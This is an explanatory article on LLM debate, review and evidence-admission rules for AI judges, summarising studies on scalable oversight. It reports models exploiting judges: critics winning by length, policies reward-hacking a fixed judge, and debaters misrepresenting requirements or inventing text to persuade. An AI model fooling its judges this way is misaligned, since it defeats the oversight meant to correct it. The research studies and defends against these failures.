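# Judges that admit only verified evidence in AI debate and review

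## What does it mean to admit only verified evidence?

A large language model, or LLM, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text in reply to a prompt. People now use these models to assess work as well as to produce it. One model writes an answer or a piece of software, and a second model reads it and returns a score, a preference or a list of faults. A *judge* is any model or human that assesses material in this way. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use these judgments to rank models against each other, to reward a model during training, and to choose the machine-written text on which later models will train. A judge that is easy to fool can therefore distort model rankings and the training of other models, as well as individual grades.

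Work is hardest to judge when the judge could not have done it. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work accurately *scalable oversight*. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a model to determine, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has broken. A supervisor who had to reread the records for every answer would gain little from the model. One approach is to have another model look for flaws in the answer and argue against it. In *debate*, proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks between them. The opponents are meant to point out flaws that the judge can recognise but would never have found alone.

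*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. It used nine question-answering tasks, with weaker models standing in for human judges. Debate gave more accurate verdicts across the tasks, but consultancy was probably easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly improved accuracy only when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not.

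Multi-model *review* is looser: one or more models inspect a piece of work and report what they find. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied an arrangement between debate and review, in which a *proposer* offers a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic may agree or disagree with it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's speech instead of checking it.

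Arguments can also mislead a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write and criticise mathematical solutions in front of a weaker judge. At its peak, training with the critic gave slightly better solutions than training without it (74.7% correct against 72.6%), and it kept the judge reliable for longer. But in early runs without a word limit, the critiques kept growing and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Basing the verdict only on checked evidence is a response to this weakness.

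### Two reviewers and an average

Suppose two models review this small Python function, which averages a list of numbers:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Reviewer A reports that the function `average` fails on an empty list. Reviewer B reports that it is safe because Python's `sum` returns 0 for an empty list. A judge who knows no Python could side with whoever sounds more experienced. Running `average([])` once shows that Reviewer A is right, because the length of the list is zero and Python stops with a division-by-zero error.

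### From proposal to verdict

Designs that admit only verified evidence mostly follow the same order. Models propose *findings*, each of which is one assertion together with the evidence offered for it. Reviewer A's finding, for example, would pair "`average` fails on an empty list" with the call that shows it. Something checks the evidence, and a rule admits or excludes each finding. The *adjudicator*, which may be a model, a human or a fixed rule, then issues a verdict based on the admitted findings or declines to decide.

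A fact-checking system called the Tribunal has all of these steps. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested it on 300 claims, each with a packet of usually eight short passages. Two models propose findings, one looking for the strongest case and the other for counter-evidence, and each finding must quote the packet. A program then drops any quotation that does not appear as one unbroken span in the cited passage. The remaining quotations go to an *auditor*, a separate model that reports whether each one shows the claim to be true, shows it to be false, or does neither. The auditor does not see which model proposed the finding or whether that model meant it to support or refute the claim.

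Under the *admission rule*, a finding can count towards the verdict only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and further conditions on dates, quantities and scope are met. With a small model in every role, 208 of 388 findings were admitted. Most of the rest failed because the auditor found neither support nor contradiction in the quoted words.

A fixed rule then computes the verdict. If admitted findings refute the claim and none supports it, the verdict is "refuted"; the reverse gives "supported". The output is a *certificate*, a verdict together with the admitted findings it rests on. If no finding is admitted, the procedure ends in an *abstention*. The Tribunal issued certificates on 166 of the 300 claims, so its *coverage*, the share of cases on which it gave a verdict, was 55%. About 78% of those certificates had the right verdict, so a certificate records why the rules allowed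 a verdict but does not guarantee that the verdict is true.

Sauron, a system from Scale AI, follows the same order when it grades whether an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by operating software) did what a user asked. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes how an investigating model submits each claim with the exact location of its source. A program compares plain values with the source, so a claim that an account lookup returned $200 fails if the record shows $250. A second model checks claims that need interpretation, seeing only the claim and the cited passage. Rejected claims go back to the investigating model with a reason, and it can try again.

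Designers have to choose what happens when too little gets through. The Tribunal abstains. Sauron marks a requirement as unmet if its budget runs out first. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program overrules the judge and substitutes "not enough information" whenever the judge's own reply fails to show a passage behind its verdict. Sauron's default makes sense when an agent has to earn credit, but it turns missing evidence into a rejection, and some of those will be *false rejects*, cases where the procedure turns down something right. (A *false accept* is the opposite, passing something wrong.)

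Treating "unverified" as "false" can be a mistake. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a program that traces the numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to the agents' own result files. Human annotators could trace 57% of the numbers the program failed to trace in one sample, and 72% in another. In the averaging example, a typo in reviewer A's quotation would get the finding excluded even though the function does crash.

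### Telling the judge, or keeping the material out

Suppose reviewer B adds that the project's senior engineers have all confirmed the function is safe, and nobody has checked this. Under an *instructed restriction*, the judge reads the sentence along with everything else but is told to trust only what is marked "verified". Under an *enforced restriction*, code keeps the sentence out of the decision, whether or not a judge would have believed it.

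Telling a judge to disregard irrelevant material works some of the time. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score the same 20 texts with and without a note giving a lower score, described as an earlier one but in fact random. Seven of the eight scored reliably lower with the note. A warning to disregard the note did not help on one summarisation task, where the note lowered scores by 0.46 points on a five-point scale with the warning and 0.43 without it. It helped on a task of sorting messages by compliance category, where a wrong label in the notes had changed 10% of one model's correct judgements to that label, and the warning cut this to 4%. Nobody can tell in advance whether such an instruction will work, so it needs testing on each model and task, whereas leaving the irrelevant material out needs no such test.

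The last step, deciding, has the same problem. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models claims with evidence on both sides, provided a "conflicting" label for such claims, and explicitly forbade picking a side. The models still picked a side on 21% to 48% of these claims. When asked afresh whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. This is a fairly strong argument for computing the verdict by rule.

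In the Tribunal, the rules run after the models have finished, and "no model can waive them". A model writes the explanation that accompanies a certificate, but if its verdict differs from the computed one, the program records the disagreement and keeps the computed verdict. *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts values from clinical-trial papers, instead enforces an order of work. The model that settles disagreements must extract the value itself before it can see the other models' candidates, and the tools available to it at each stage prevent it from seeing them earlier. *Bounded Loops* (2026) covers the case where an output must pass both a fixed test and a model judge. Text that persuades the judge cannot make a failing output pass, because the test does not use that text.

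The Tribunal's code can guarantee that nothing enters the verdict without the auditor's agreement, but the auditor is itself a model and may misread a quotation. Pavlíček and colleagues describe their procedure as close to a second judge that reads one quotation at a time.

### Four questions about a piece of evidence

A judge can ask whether evidence is genuine, whether it supports the claim, whether it distinguishes between the rival answers, and whether anything decisive is missing. The averaging function shows that evidence can pass one of these tests and fail the next, so confirming that it is genuine is not enough.

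Reviewer B's remark that `sum` returns 0 for an empty list is true and easy to confirm, but it does not support the claim that the function is safe, because the division comes afterwards. This kind of failure is common. Among the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in a hand-labelled sample of 256, about four in five existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only tests whether the number appears somewhere accepted 87% to 95% of such misattributions. To test the Tribunal, researchers gave it the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, with only passages about other claims as evidence. One passage mentioned "a prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted it as refuting the claim, the auditor agreed, and the system issued a certificate. The same quotation failed when a larger model was the auditor.

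Now suppose reviewer B runs `average([2, 4, 6])` and gets 4. The result is genuine and supports the statement that the function computes averages, but it doesn't help settle the dispute because reviewer A also expected 4. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that failed in this way. The pipeline had to pick the correct one of two programs by generating small checkable claims about each, but in 77% of comparisons it used the same questions for both, and it declared most comparisons a tie. Withholding the comparisons with identical questions raised its accuracy from 21% to 37% on the half that remained, still far below the 73% that the same model reached when simply asked which program was right.

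Completeness is the most awkward of the four questions. Suppose reviewer A quotes the line `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` to show that a function fails on an empty list. The quotation passes the first three questions because the line is in the file, dividing by a length of zero does support the failure, and the point contradicts reviewer B. But if the line above it in the file returns 0 for an empty list, reviewer A is wrong. Running the function on an empty list would catch this, since the run goes through the extra line too. Even when the run does produce an error, the failure may not be worth delaying a release for if no other part of the program ever passes an empty list.

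Omissions are also hard to confirm, because there is no passage to point at. *One note in three* (2026) had a panel check suspected errors in clinical notes written by AI systems. The panel confirmed 32% of the suspected wrong doses and measured values, and 6% of the suspected omissions. Some of that gap may exist because the suspected omissions were less well founded, but the study's explanation is that a dose can be checked against the text, while confirming an omission requires a judgement about what the note should have included.

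### What counts as a check

The survey by You and colleagues excludes any system that merely gives its models role names, calls them more often or has them vote. Ten copies of reviewer B would vote that the function is safe without any of them having run it. The checks that do add evidence can be roughly ranked by how little they leave to a model's opinion.

| Check | In the averaging example | What it leaves open |
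| --- | --- | --- |
| String match | A program finds the quoted line in the file | Whether the line means what the reviewer claims |
| Second reader | Another model, given the line and the assertion, agrees that it fails on an empty list | Whether both models made the same mistake |
| Executed test | `average([])` stops with an error | Every input that nobody tried |
| Machine-checked proof | A computer accepts a proof covering every possible list | Whether the formal statement describes the real program |

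String matching goes back to early debate experiments with language models, in which a tool checked whether a debater's quotation appeared in the article. It is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it answers only the first of the four questions. A second reader can address the others, but different models tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would predict, a problem called *correlated errors*. When a Tribunal certificate and an ordinary judge were both wrong about a claim, they gave the same wrong verdict about three times in five, compared with the one in three expected from independent guessing.

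A test's result doesn't depend on the model's opinion, but the model still chooses which test to run, as reviewer B did with `[2, 4, 6]`. A proof removes the need to choose inputs, but the statement being proved must describe the code correctly. Lean, a widely used program for checking proofs, treats a rational number divided by zero as zero by convention. A careless translation of `average` into Lean would therefore yield a valid proof, accepted by Lean, that the average of an empty list is 0, even though the Python function crashes on an empty list.

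## Why not let the judge weigh the whole argument?

Keeping unverified material out of the verdict means losing some that is true and useful. The simpler design, which debate usually uses, gives the judge everything the models wrote, asks it to check what it can, and relies on it to weigh the rest. In 2026, several groups studied how judges handle full arguments. The results for language-model judges are mostly discouraging, though there are real exceptions.

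### What a critic adds

The most detailed record comes from Elasky and colleagues, who found that a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. A strong model wrote a solution to a problem. A second copy, acting as critic, read the solution and declared it right or wrong. The two copies then wrote two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judged the solution. In consultancy, the first model explained its own solution. The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The judge saw the problem and the whole solution but did not run any code.

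The judges' scores are in macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Judges tend to approve solutions, which can inflate their accuracy. If 61% of solutions are right, a judge that approves every one is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 macro-F1 points in the three successful pairings, but a simpler judge prompt halved the gain to 7 points for one of them, a pair of Alibaba's Qwen models. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. With Google's Gemini models on the puzzles, the judge approved a wrong solution in 18% of all cases under consultancy and 8% under debate.

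The debate after the critic's opening statement rarely changed the verdict. In 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate. With Anthropic's Opus models, the short version cost about half as much per puzzle ($0.76 against $1.55).

A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added competition mathematics and reported gains over consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the five, adding a critic only undid the harm done by consultancy's one-sided explanation. On mathematics, OpenAI's gpt-oss models scored 0.75 with debate and 0.68 with consultancy, but the judge also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution.

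### Restating instead of checking

In one transcript from a failed pairing, the proposer's program printed 4 for input 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic pointed out that the program fails on 0. The judge then wrote a table of checks and claimed in the row for 0 that the program has a special case that prints 1, but it has no such case. The judge approved the program with 0.99 confidence.

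To find out how common this is, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and label how each judge had reached them. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic in the transcript, that fell to between 16% and 31%. The judge had been instructed to verify the solution itself and to treat both sides critically, so this is another case of a judge that did not reliably follow its instructions.

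The wrong approvals followed different patterns on the two kinds of task. On the puzzles, 89% to 100% of them came from *copying the proposer's framing*, in which the judge checked whether the solution obeyed the proposer's rule but not whether the rule was right. One proposer described its answer as four quarters, each a copy or mirror image of the input. The judge confirmed row by row that the solution fitted this description, but did not test the description on a worked example in the puzzle that contradicts it.

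On code, the two weaker judges mostly restated the proposer's claims as if that were checking, and such shortcuts accounted for 92% to 100% of their wrong approvals. Across all the judges on code, 35% to 70% of wrong approvals involved trying only inputs that the proposer or critic had already put in the transcript. Reviewer B's `average([2, 4, 6])` is one such test. One model produced the labels and no human has checked a sample of them, so the large differences between settings are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

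Even the judges that did check relied heavily on the critic. In the mathematics follow-up, the judge in the stronger Qwen pairing had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must reflect harder questions, on which critics err more often, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". The same judge had shown its own working in at least 94% of its correct verdicts on code, so visible working is poor evidence that a judge reached its verdict independently.

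Debate had worse results in an earlier experiment with smaller models, which Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026. GPT-5-mini argued before GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B before Qwen3-4B, on programming tasks and an older set of grid puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, with no speeches, worked as well or better in nearly every condition.

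The damage was greatest when two GPT-5-mini proposers each defended their own program and the judge could approve both, one or neither. The judge approved 30% of wrong programs when it saw only the answers, 39% when each proposer also gave an unopposed explanation (consultancy), and 90% after a debate. When both programs were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time under debate and 62% under consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako explain that the judge sees two confident models answer each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge reached from the answers alone, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

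The later, positive results used stronger models, and the team had also dropped the two-proposer format because it gave the proposers no incentive to engage with each other's work. Greater capability is probably the main reason for the improvement, since debate between a single proposer and a critic had also mostly failed to help the smaller models. Five or eight pairings are too few to be sure of this.

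### Agreement that hides the errors

When several judges vote, their disagreements show where to look for mistakes. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies decide independently whether each of 600 short programs was correct. On the 98 programs that split the panel four to three, the majority was right 65% of the time, compared with 86% on the rest. Someone who could test only a few programs would do well to start with those 98.

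Shu then let the judges debate. In each of three rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and decided again. To measure how much a check could still help at each stage, Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its test cases, doing this for each of the seven judges in turn. The table covers the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

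| Stage | Unanimous verdicts | Four-to-three splits | Verdicts changed by a test result, out of 2,037 substitutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before debate | 39.5% | 10 | 8 |
| After round 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic behind the last column is simple. Replacing one vote out of seven can change the majority only if the vote stood at four to three. The expected change in accuracy is therefore

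P(split 4–3) × [P(test corrects a wrong majority | split) − P(test spoils a right majority | split)].

Debate reduces the first factor to zero, so the quality of the test no longer matters. The benefit lost here was small, because the eight changes, all corrections, concerned only two programs.

Losing disagreement as a warning of error was more serious. Accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before debate, the panel was wrong on 24 programs and had split on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22 and unanimous on all of them.

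In Shu's controls, asking each judge to take a second careful look, without any information about the others, produced 80% of the rise in unanimity, which suggests that persuasion was not the main cause. Showing the others' real verdicts without their reasons brought this to 92%, and the full arguments added only 4.3 percentage points of unanimity. When Shu showed the judges random verdicts, about 90% of their changes of mind went towards the random majority. Shu therefore advises running the checks before asking anybody to look again, with or without a debate.

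These figures cover the easier half of the programs. Shu had to drop 309 of the 600 because at least one judge's reply was unreadable, and the dropped programs were much more often contested. Most of the unreadable replies came from a single model. The other six judges showed the same jump in the first round, from 55% to 95% unanimous, but on a similarly reduced set of programs.

Discussion aimed at consensus can also reduce accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 either a correct or a mistaken general belief about a scientific topic, had them read a debate, and then had panels of three discuss it until they agreed. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Accuracy fell from 93% to 82% in panels where most judges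 held the correct belief.

When seven copies of one model judged together without having to agree, outvoted judges who were right gave up the right answer 17% of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong switched to it only 9% of the time. In panels that mixed models from several companies, those rates were 11% and 28%. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different persona, so it isn't clear how much the choice of models contributed.

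Two models can reach a false consensus without any vote. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, built a code review loop in which a reviewer writes a review and a critic audits it, back and forth until they agree. They ran it on 100 real code changes and compared its comments with those human reviewers had left, using an F1 score that rewards matching the humans' comments and penalises extra ones. The loop scored 0.457, lower than the 0.495 scored by a reviewer working alone.

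Two cases show how the agreement went wrong. In one, the reviewer listed a real bug along with a few tentative concerns, and the critic endorsed them all and added a speculative bug. In the other, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer answered with a confident rebuttal that cited no code, and the critic gave in, so the bug was left out of the final review.

Qiu and Gill fixed this by changing only the prompts. The critic now had three options: agree, disagree and cite code that contradicts the reviewer, or raise a concern it could not tie to any code. The reviewer had to answer a concern by citing code, then keep the bug if the code confirmed it or drop the bug if the code refuted it. If the models followed these rules, a confident reply that cited no code could no longer end a dispute. The score rose to 0.533, the best of the five versions they compared.

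The restriction is only an instruction, however, and no program checks the citations. Qiu and Gill also tested the repair on the same 100 changes whose failures had prompted it, so the improvement may be smaller on new changes.

### Letting a model overrule the vote

If majorities are sometimes wrong, another model could read the whole debate and decide when to side with the minority. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies answered 1,754 test questions, debated for two rounds and voted. They still split two to one on 686 questions, far more often than Shu's judges did, perhaps because one of the three had instructions to resist conformity. The dissenting model was right in 175 of those splits, about a quarter.

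He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full debate logs and asked it to rule on these splits. It overturned the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, a precision of 42.7%. That is better than the 25.5% expected from siding with dissenters at random, but overturning votes raises accuracy only when precision is above 50%. Overall accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points compared with leaving the votes alone.

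They then trained a small statistical classifier on 22 features of each log, such as how often other models endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the dissenter held its position throughout, and how many models switched sides without giving a substantive reason. The classifier overturned a vote only when its estimate that the dissenter was right passed a threshold, which He and colleagues set so that at least 95% of the correct majorities would stand. It made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, a precision of 81.2%, and raised accuracy by 1.71 points. Because it was cautious, it reversed the vote for only 22% of the dissenters who were right, compared with 40% for GPT-4o.

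The comparison changes both the decider and the confidence required to act. GPT-4o might have done better with a threshold of its own, but He and colleagues did not try that. They also tuned the classifier's threshold separately for each set of questions, using the same predictions they scored it on. With one threshold for all the sets, the gain was 1.08 points.

The classifier also doesn't verify any evidence. It measures how the models behaved, and eight of its features are GPT-4o's assessments of the arguments, although removing them lowered performance by only 0.29 points. The result supports limiting how a debate log can affect the verdict, but it doesn't show that admitting only checked facts is the best limit.

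### What arguments carry besides facts

A list of verified facts can leave out the reasoning that connects them. In the averaging example, a judge might receive two verified findings, that the function divides by `len(xs)` and that an empty list has length zero. A judge who doesn't know that dividing by zero stops a Python program cannot see why these findings matter, and no quotation from the file will explain it. The explanation is an inference, so a rule that admits only matched quotations would exclude it.

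One of the successful debates recorded by Elasky and colleagues depended on an inference of this kind. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of *n* connected points, in which a certain total equals a requested number. The proposer's program treated *n* as the smallest possible total, so it accepted some totals that no tree can have. Judging alone, the weaker model traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge worked through that argument, tried a three-point tree with a total that was too small, and found that the program built a tree with the wrong total. The judge had the entire program from the start, but it lacked a reason to try that input before the critic made its argument.

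People benefited from full arguments too. Carro and colleagues asked online participants to choose between two statements about little-known technologies, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, which is a real improvement but still not high for a two-way choice. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Consultancy did not help (51% before, 49% after). The best result came from combining several people's answers after the debate, weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

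The same kind of debate had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The human participants knew little about these topics, whereas the models' training data probably included the facts, so the models had less to gain. This fits the older finding that judges do clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters can read an article that the judge cannot.

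The opposing argument has another use in training. A model trained against a fixed judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards keep rising while its answers get worse. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's objections slowed this down. Debate closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on a program that checks the final answer. Models learned to exploit a weaker judge faster, but an extra round of rebuttal made up for that.

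The 150-word limit that kept the critic from winning on length also kept it from explaining subtle points, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The limit also did not check whether the critic's claims were true.

Arguments also helped models produce better work. On a set of programming problems, Qiu and Gill's review loop raised the share of correct programs from 77% for a model working alone to 87%. A larger team, whose three reviewers never saw each other's comments, reached 82%. On a second benchmark of 500 real software faults, the loop solved 75.2%, compared with 71.6% for the model alone, but used about 4.5 times as much text. In one of these repairs, the reviewer and critic traced a fault to its cause while other methods patched the symptom. In another, the reviewer asked a speculative question and the critic let it stand, which led to unnecessary changes that broke a repair the model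 alone had got right. Hidden tests determined whether each repair worked, so a persuasive discussion could lead to a bad repair but could not make it pass.

This suggests a way to keep much of the benefit of argument without basing the verdict on the judge's impression of it. Models can argue freely while they look for evidence, as long as the argument ends in something that can be checked. Anyone can check the critic's point about the tree by running the program on a total that is too small and seeing what it prints.

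Many important inferences do not end in something a judge can verify. An experiment may have a hidden confound (some other factor that could explain its result), or a research proposal may rest on a doubtful causal assumption. A strict admission rule might exclude the sentence that explains the flaw. Elasky and colleagues expect a critic to be useful for this kind of work, but they have tested it only on problems whose answers a program can check.

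## Is it enough to mark which quotations are genuine?

A designer who wants to keep a critic's explanations but not its inventions has a cheap option, which is to let the judge read everything and have a program mark the genuine quotations. Several later designs take this arrangement from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, who tested it on models and on people. (A similar tool had appeared the year before in a progress report by Ansh Radhakrishnan, one of the team.)

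### A story the judge cannot read

The test used reading-comprehension questions about old science-fiction stories, which were typically about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Khan and colleagues kept only questions answered correctly by every reader with unlimited time and by fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds with the story. For each question they offered the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

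Two copies of a model read the story, and each argued for one answer over three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. The judge saw the question, the answers and the speeches, but never the story. With no check on quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could simply invent a different story in which that answer was right. The check works like this:

1. A debater puts tags around any words it claims to be quoting.
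2. A program strips the punctuation from both the quotation and the story and turns both into lower case.
3. The program looks for the quotation as one unbroken run of text in the story.
4. It relabels the quotation "verified" if it finds a match and "unverified" if it doesn't, and everyone sees the label from then on.
5. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations. Words in ordinary quotation marks bypass the program and count as unverified.

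In one story, the narrator, Corrigan, turns away Gorb, a man who pretends to be an alien to get a job. A debater arguing that Corrigan doesn't admire Gorb quoted Corrigan saying "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." The program would pass this line with or without the comma and the capitals, but it would reject "Goodbye, Mr. Gorb" because of the extra "e". A match doesn't show whether the farewell expresses a lack of admiration, as the debater claimed, or merely ends a conversation.

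### Debate helped, and persuasive consultants did harm

OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo served as the debaters, the consultants and the model judge. The human results come from 21 people who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| What the judge had to go on | Model judge | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant, with no opponent | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

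Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the model judge reached 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap. Human judges did nearly as well with a debate as readers in an earlier study did with the text (89%), although the questions in that study were probably a little harder. Human judges also had a good sense of when they were right. On the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% confident after a debate, their accuracy was 94%.

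Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each speech, and another model, which couldn't see the story either, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. As debaters became more persuasive, the model judge became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the selection than its opponent. But more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The suggested explanation is that models trained on human feedback already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so selection has more room to improve a consultant arguing for a wrong answer.

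Consultancy used the quotation check too, so marking the genuine quotations did not protect the judge from a skilled speaker with no opponent. A consultant with the wrong answer could quote real passages that seemed to support it and leave out the passage that refuted it. In 74% of the human judges' wrong verdicts in consultancy, one cause was that the judge could not get the decisive evidence from the consultant. These judges could question the consultant, but if no contrary passage turned up, they could not tell whether one existed.

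### Does the judge obey the labels?

Telling a judge to rely only on verified quotations works only if the judge follows the instruction. To test this, Khan and colleagues altered the labels in debates on 150 questions. For one debater at a time, they either removed the tags or changed "verified" to "unverified", leaving the quoted words alone.

With an early version of the judge's prompt, accuracy stayed about the same whichever debater's quotations were labeled "unverified". The judge trusted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to explain the labels more explicitly and give the judge extra advice for its reasoning stage. After that, accuracy was high when the wrong debater's quotations carried the label and low when the right debater's did.

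That is the behaviour the designers wanted, but it meant the judge marked down relabelled quotations that were still genuine. When a judge follows the labels, a labelling mistake can lead to a wrong verdict. With string matching, the mistakes are mostly rejections of genuine quotations. A slip like "Goodbye" can make an honest debater's quotation fail the check, but invented words can't pass unless they happen to occur in the source.

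Khan and colleagues also report that their model judges tended to give some credence to unverified quotations despite the instruction, though they don't quantify this bias. They had tuned the wording of the judges' prompt by trial and error. When they tuned the debaters' prompts the same way, improvements found on one company's models sometimes failed on another's. A designer who borrows the judges' prompt for a different model should therefore repeat the tampering test, which only requires relabelling some genuine quotations and checking whether the verdicts change.

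The human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. Of the 16 who answered a survey during the trials, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. The team did not run the tampering test on people, so it is unknown how strictly the judges followed the colour coding.

### Quotations without arguments

In an appendix, Khan and colleagues compared three kinds of speech in both debate and consultancy: arguments without the quotation system, quotations alone, and arguments with quotations. The model judge did worst with arguments alone, since a speaker with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It did best with quotations alone, much better than with quotations and arguments together. The researchers concluded that any free text helps the side that is wrong.

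They kept the arguments anyway, because people find a debate easier to read that way and the format is closer to how people use language models. The 76% in the table therefore comes from a format that was not the best for the model judge.

Speeches made only of quotations come close to an enforced restriction, because they leave the judge hardly any unverified material to believe. The comparison is therefore fairly direct evidence that keeping unchecked arguments out can work better than labelling the evidence and asking the judge to be careful. I would not generalize far from it, because the judge was a single model, no people took part as judges, and every question had an answer that careful readers could all find in the story. A quotation can settle that kind of question, but it could not have replaced the critic's argument about the smallest possible total for a tree, which no line of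 the program stated.

### Later designs built on the same check

In their 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy, Kenton and colleagues gave the debaters and the judge a tool that checked whether a passage was in the article. They extended the test from long stories to short articles and to very hard science questions with an article explaining the answer. These were the tasks where debate clearly helped, but even there it did not beat a judge who could read the article. Quotations picked by debaters carry only part of what the text contains, so it is better to let the judge read the source when it can.

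Khan and colleagues had also found no general advantage for debate without a text to quote from. They had GPT-4 debate and judge on ten standard benchmarks where all sides had the same information, and debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of them. These comparisons can't show that checked quotations caused the gains elsewhere, because the tasks with quotations were also the ones where the judge lacked information. The appendix comparison of speech formats is better evidence because it kept the story and questions the same.

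Other designs vary what gets checked, or who has to quote:

- In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), verified evidence also carries the name of its source, and the judges are people. On a disputed topic the extra label matters, because the words can be genuine and the publication unreliable.
- *GAVEL* (2026), a fact-checking system, requires evidence for each part of a claim. Code checks the identifiers and the quoted spans, but a model still chooses the label.
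- *LegalHalluLens* (2026) deals with clauses that a model has extracted from contracts. One model challenges an extraction, and the model defending it may use only verbatim quotations from the contract. A further model searches the contract independently and checks whether the clause fits its definition.

In *LegalHalluLens*, the restriction applies to what one debater may say, not to what the judge may consider. The judge reads the full transcript, including the challenger's unquoted objections, and the report of the independent search. It makes the binding decisions on content, although fixed rules limit some of them.

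### When the quotation is right and the reading is wrong

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, studied a task in which the judge has all the material. Models had to decide whether another model's response contained an error, for example whether a mathematics problem that the other model had written met a list of requirements. The score was F2, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts missed errors more heavily than false alarms.

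Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 working alone. In a competitive debate with Llama-3.1-70B, adapted from the earlier designs, the score fell to 62. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts and found debaters misrepresenting the task's requirements and making overconfident claims to win. A string match gives little protection against such misrepresentation, because a debater can copy a requirement word for word and then explain it wrongly.

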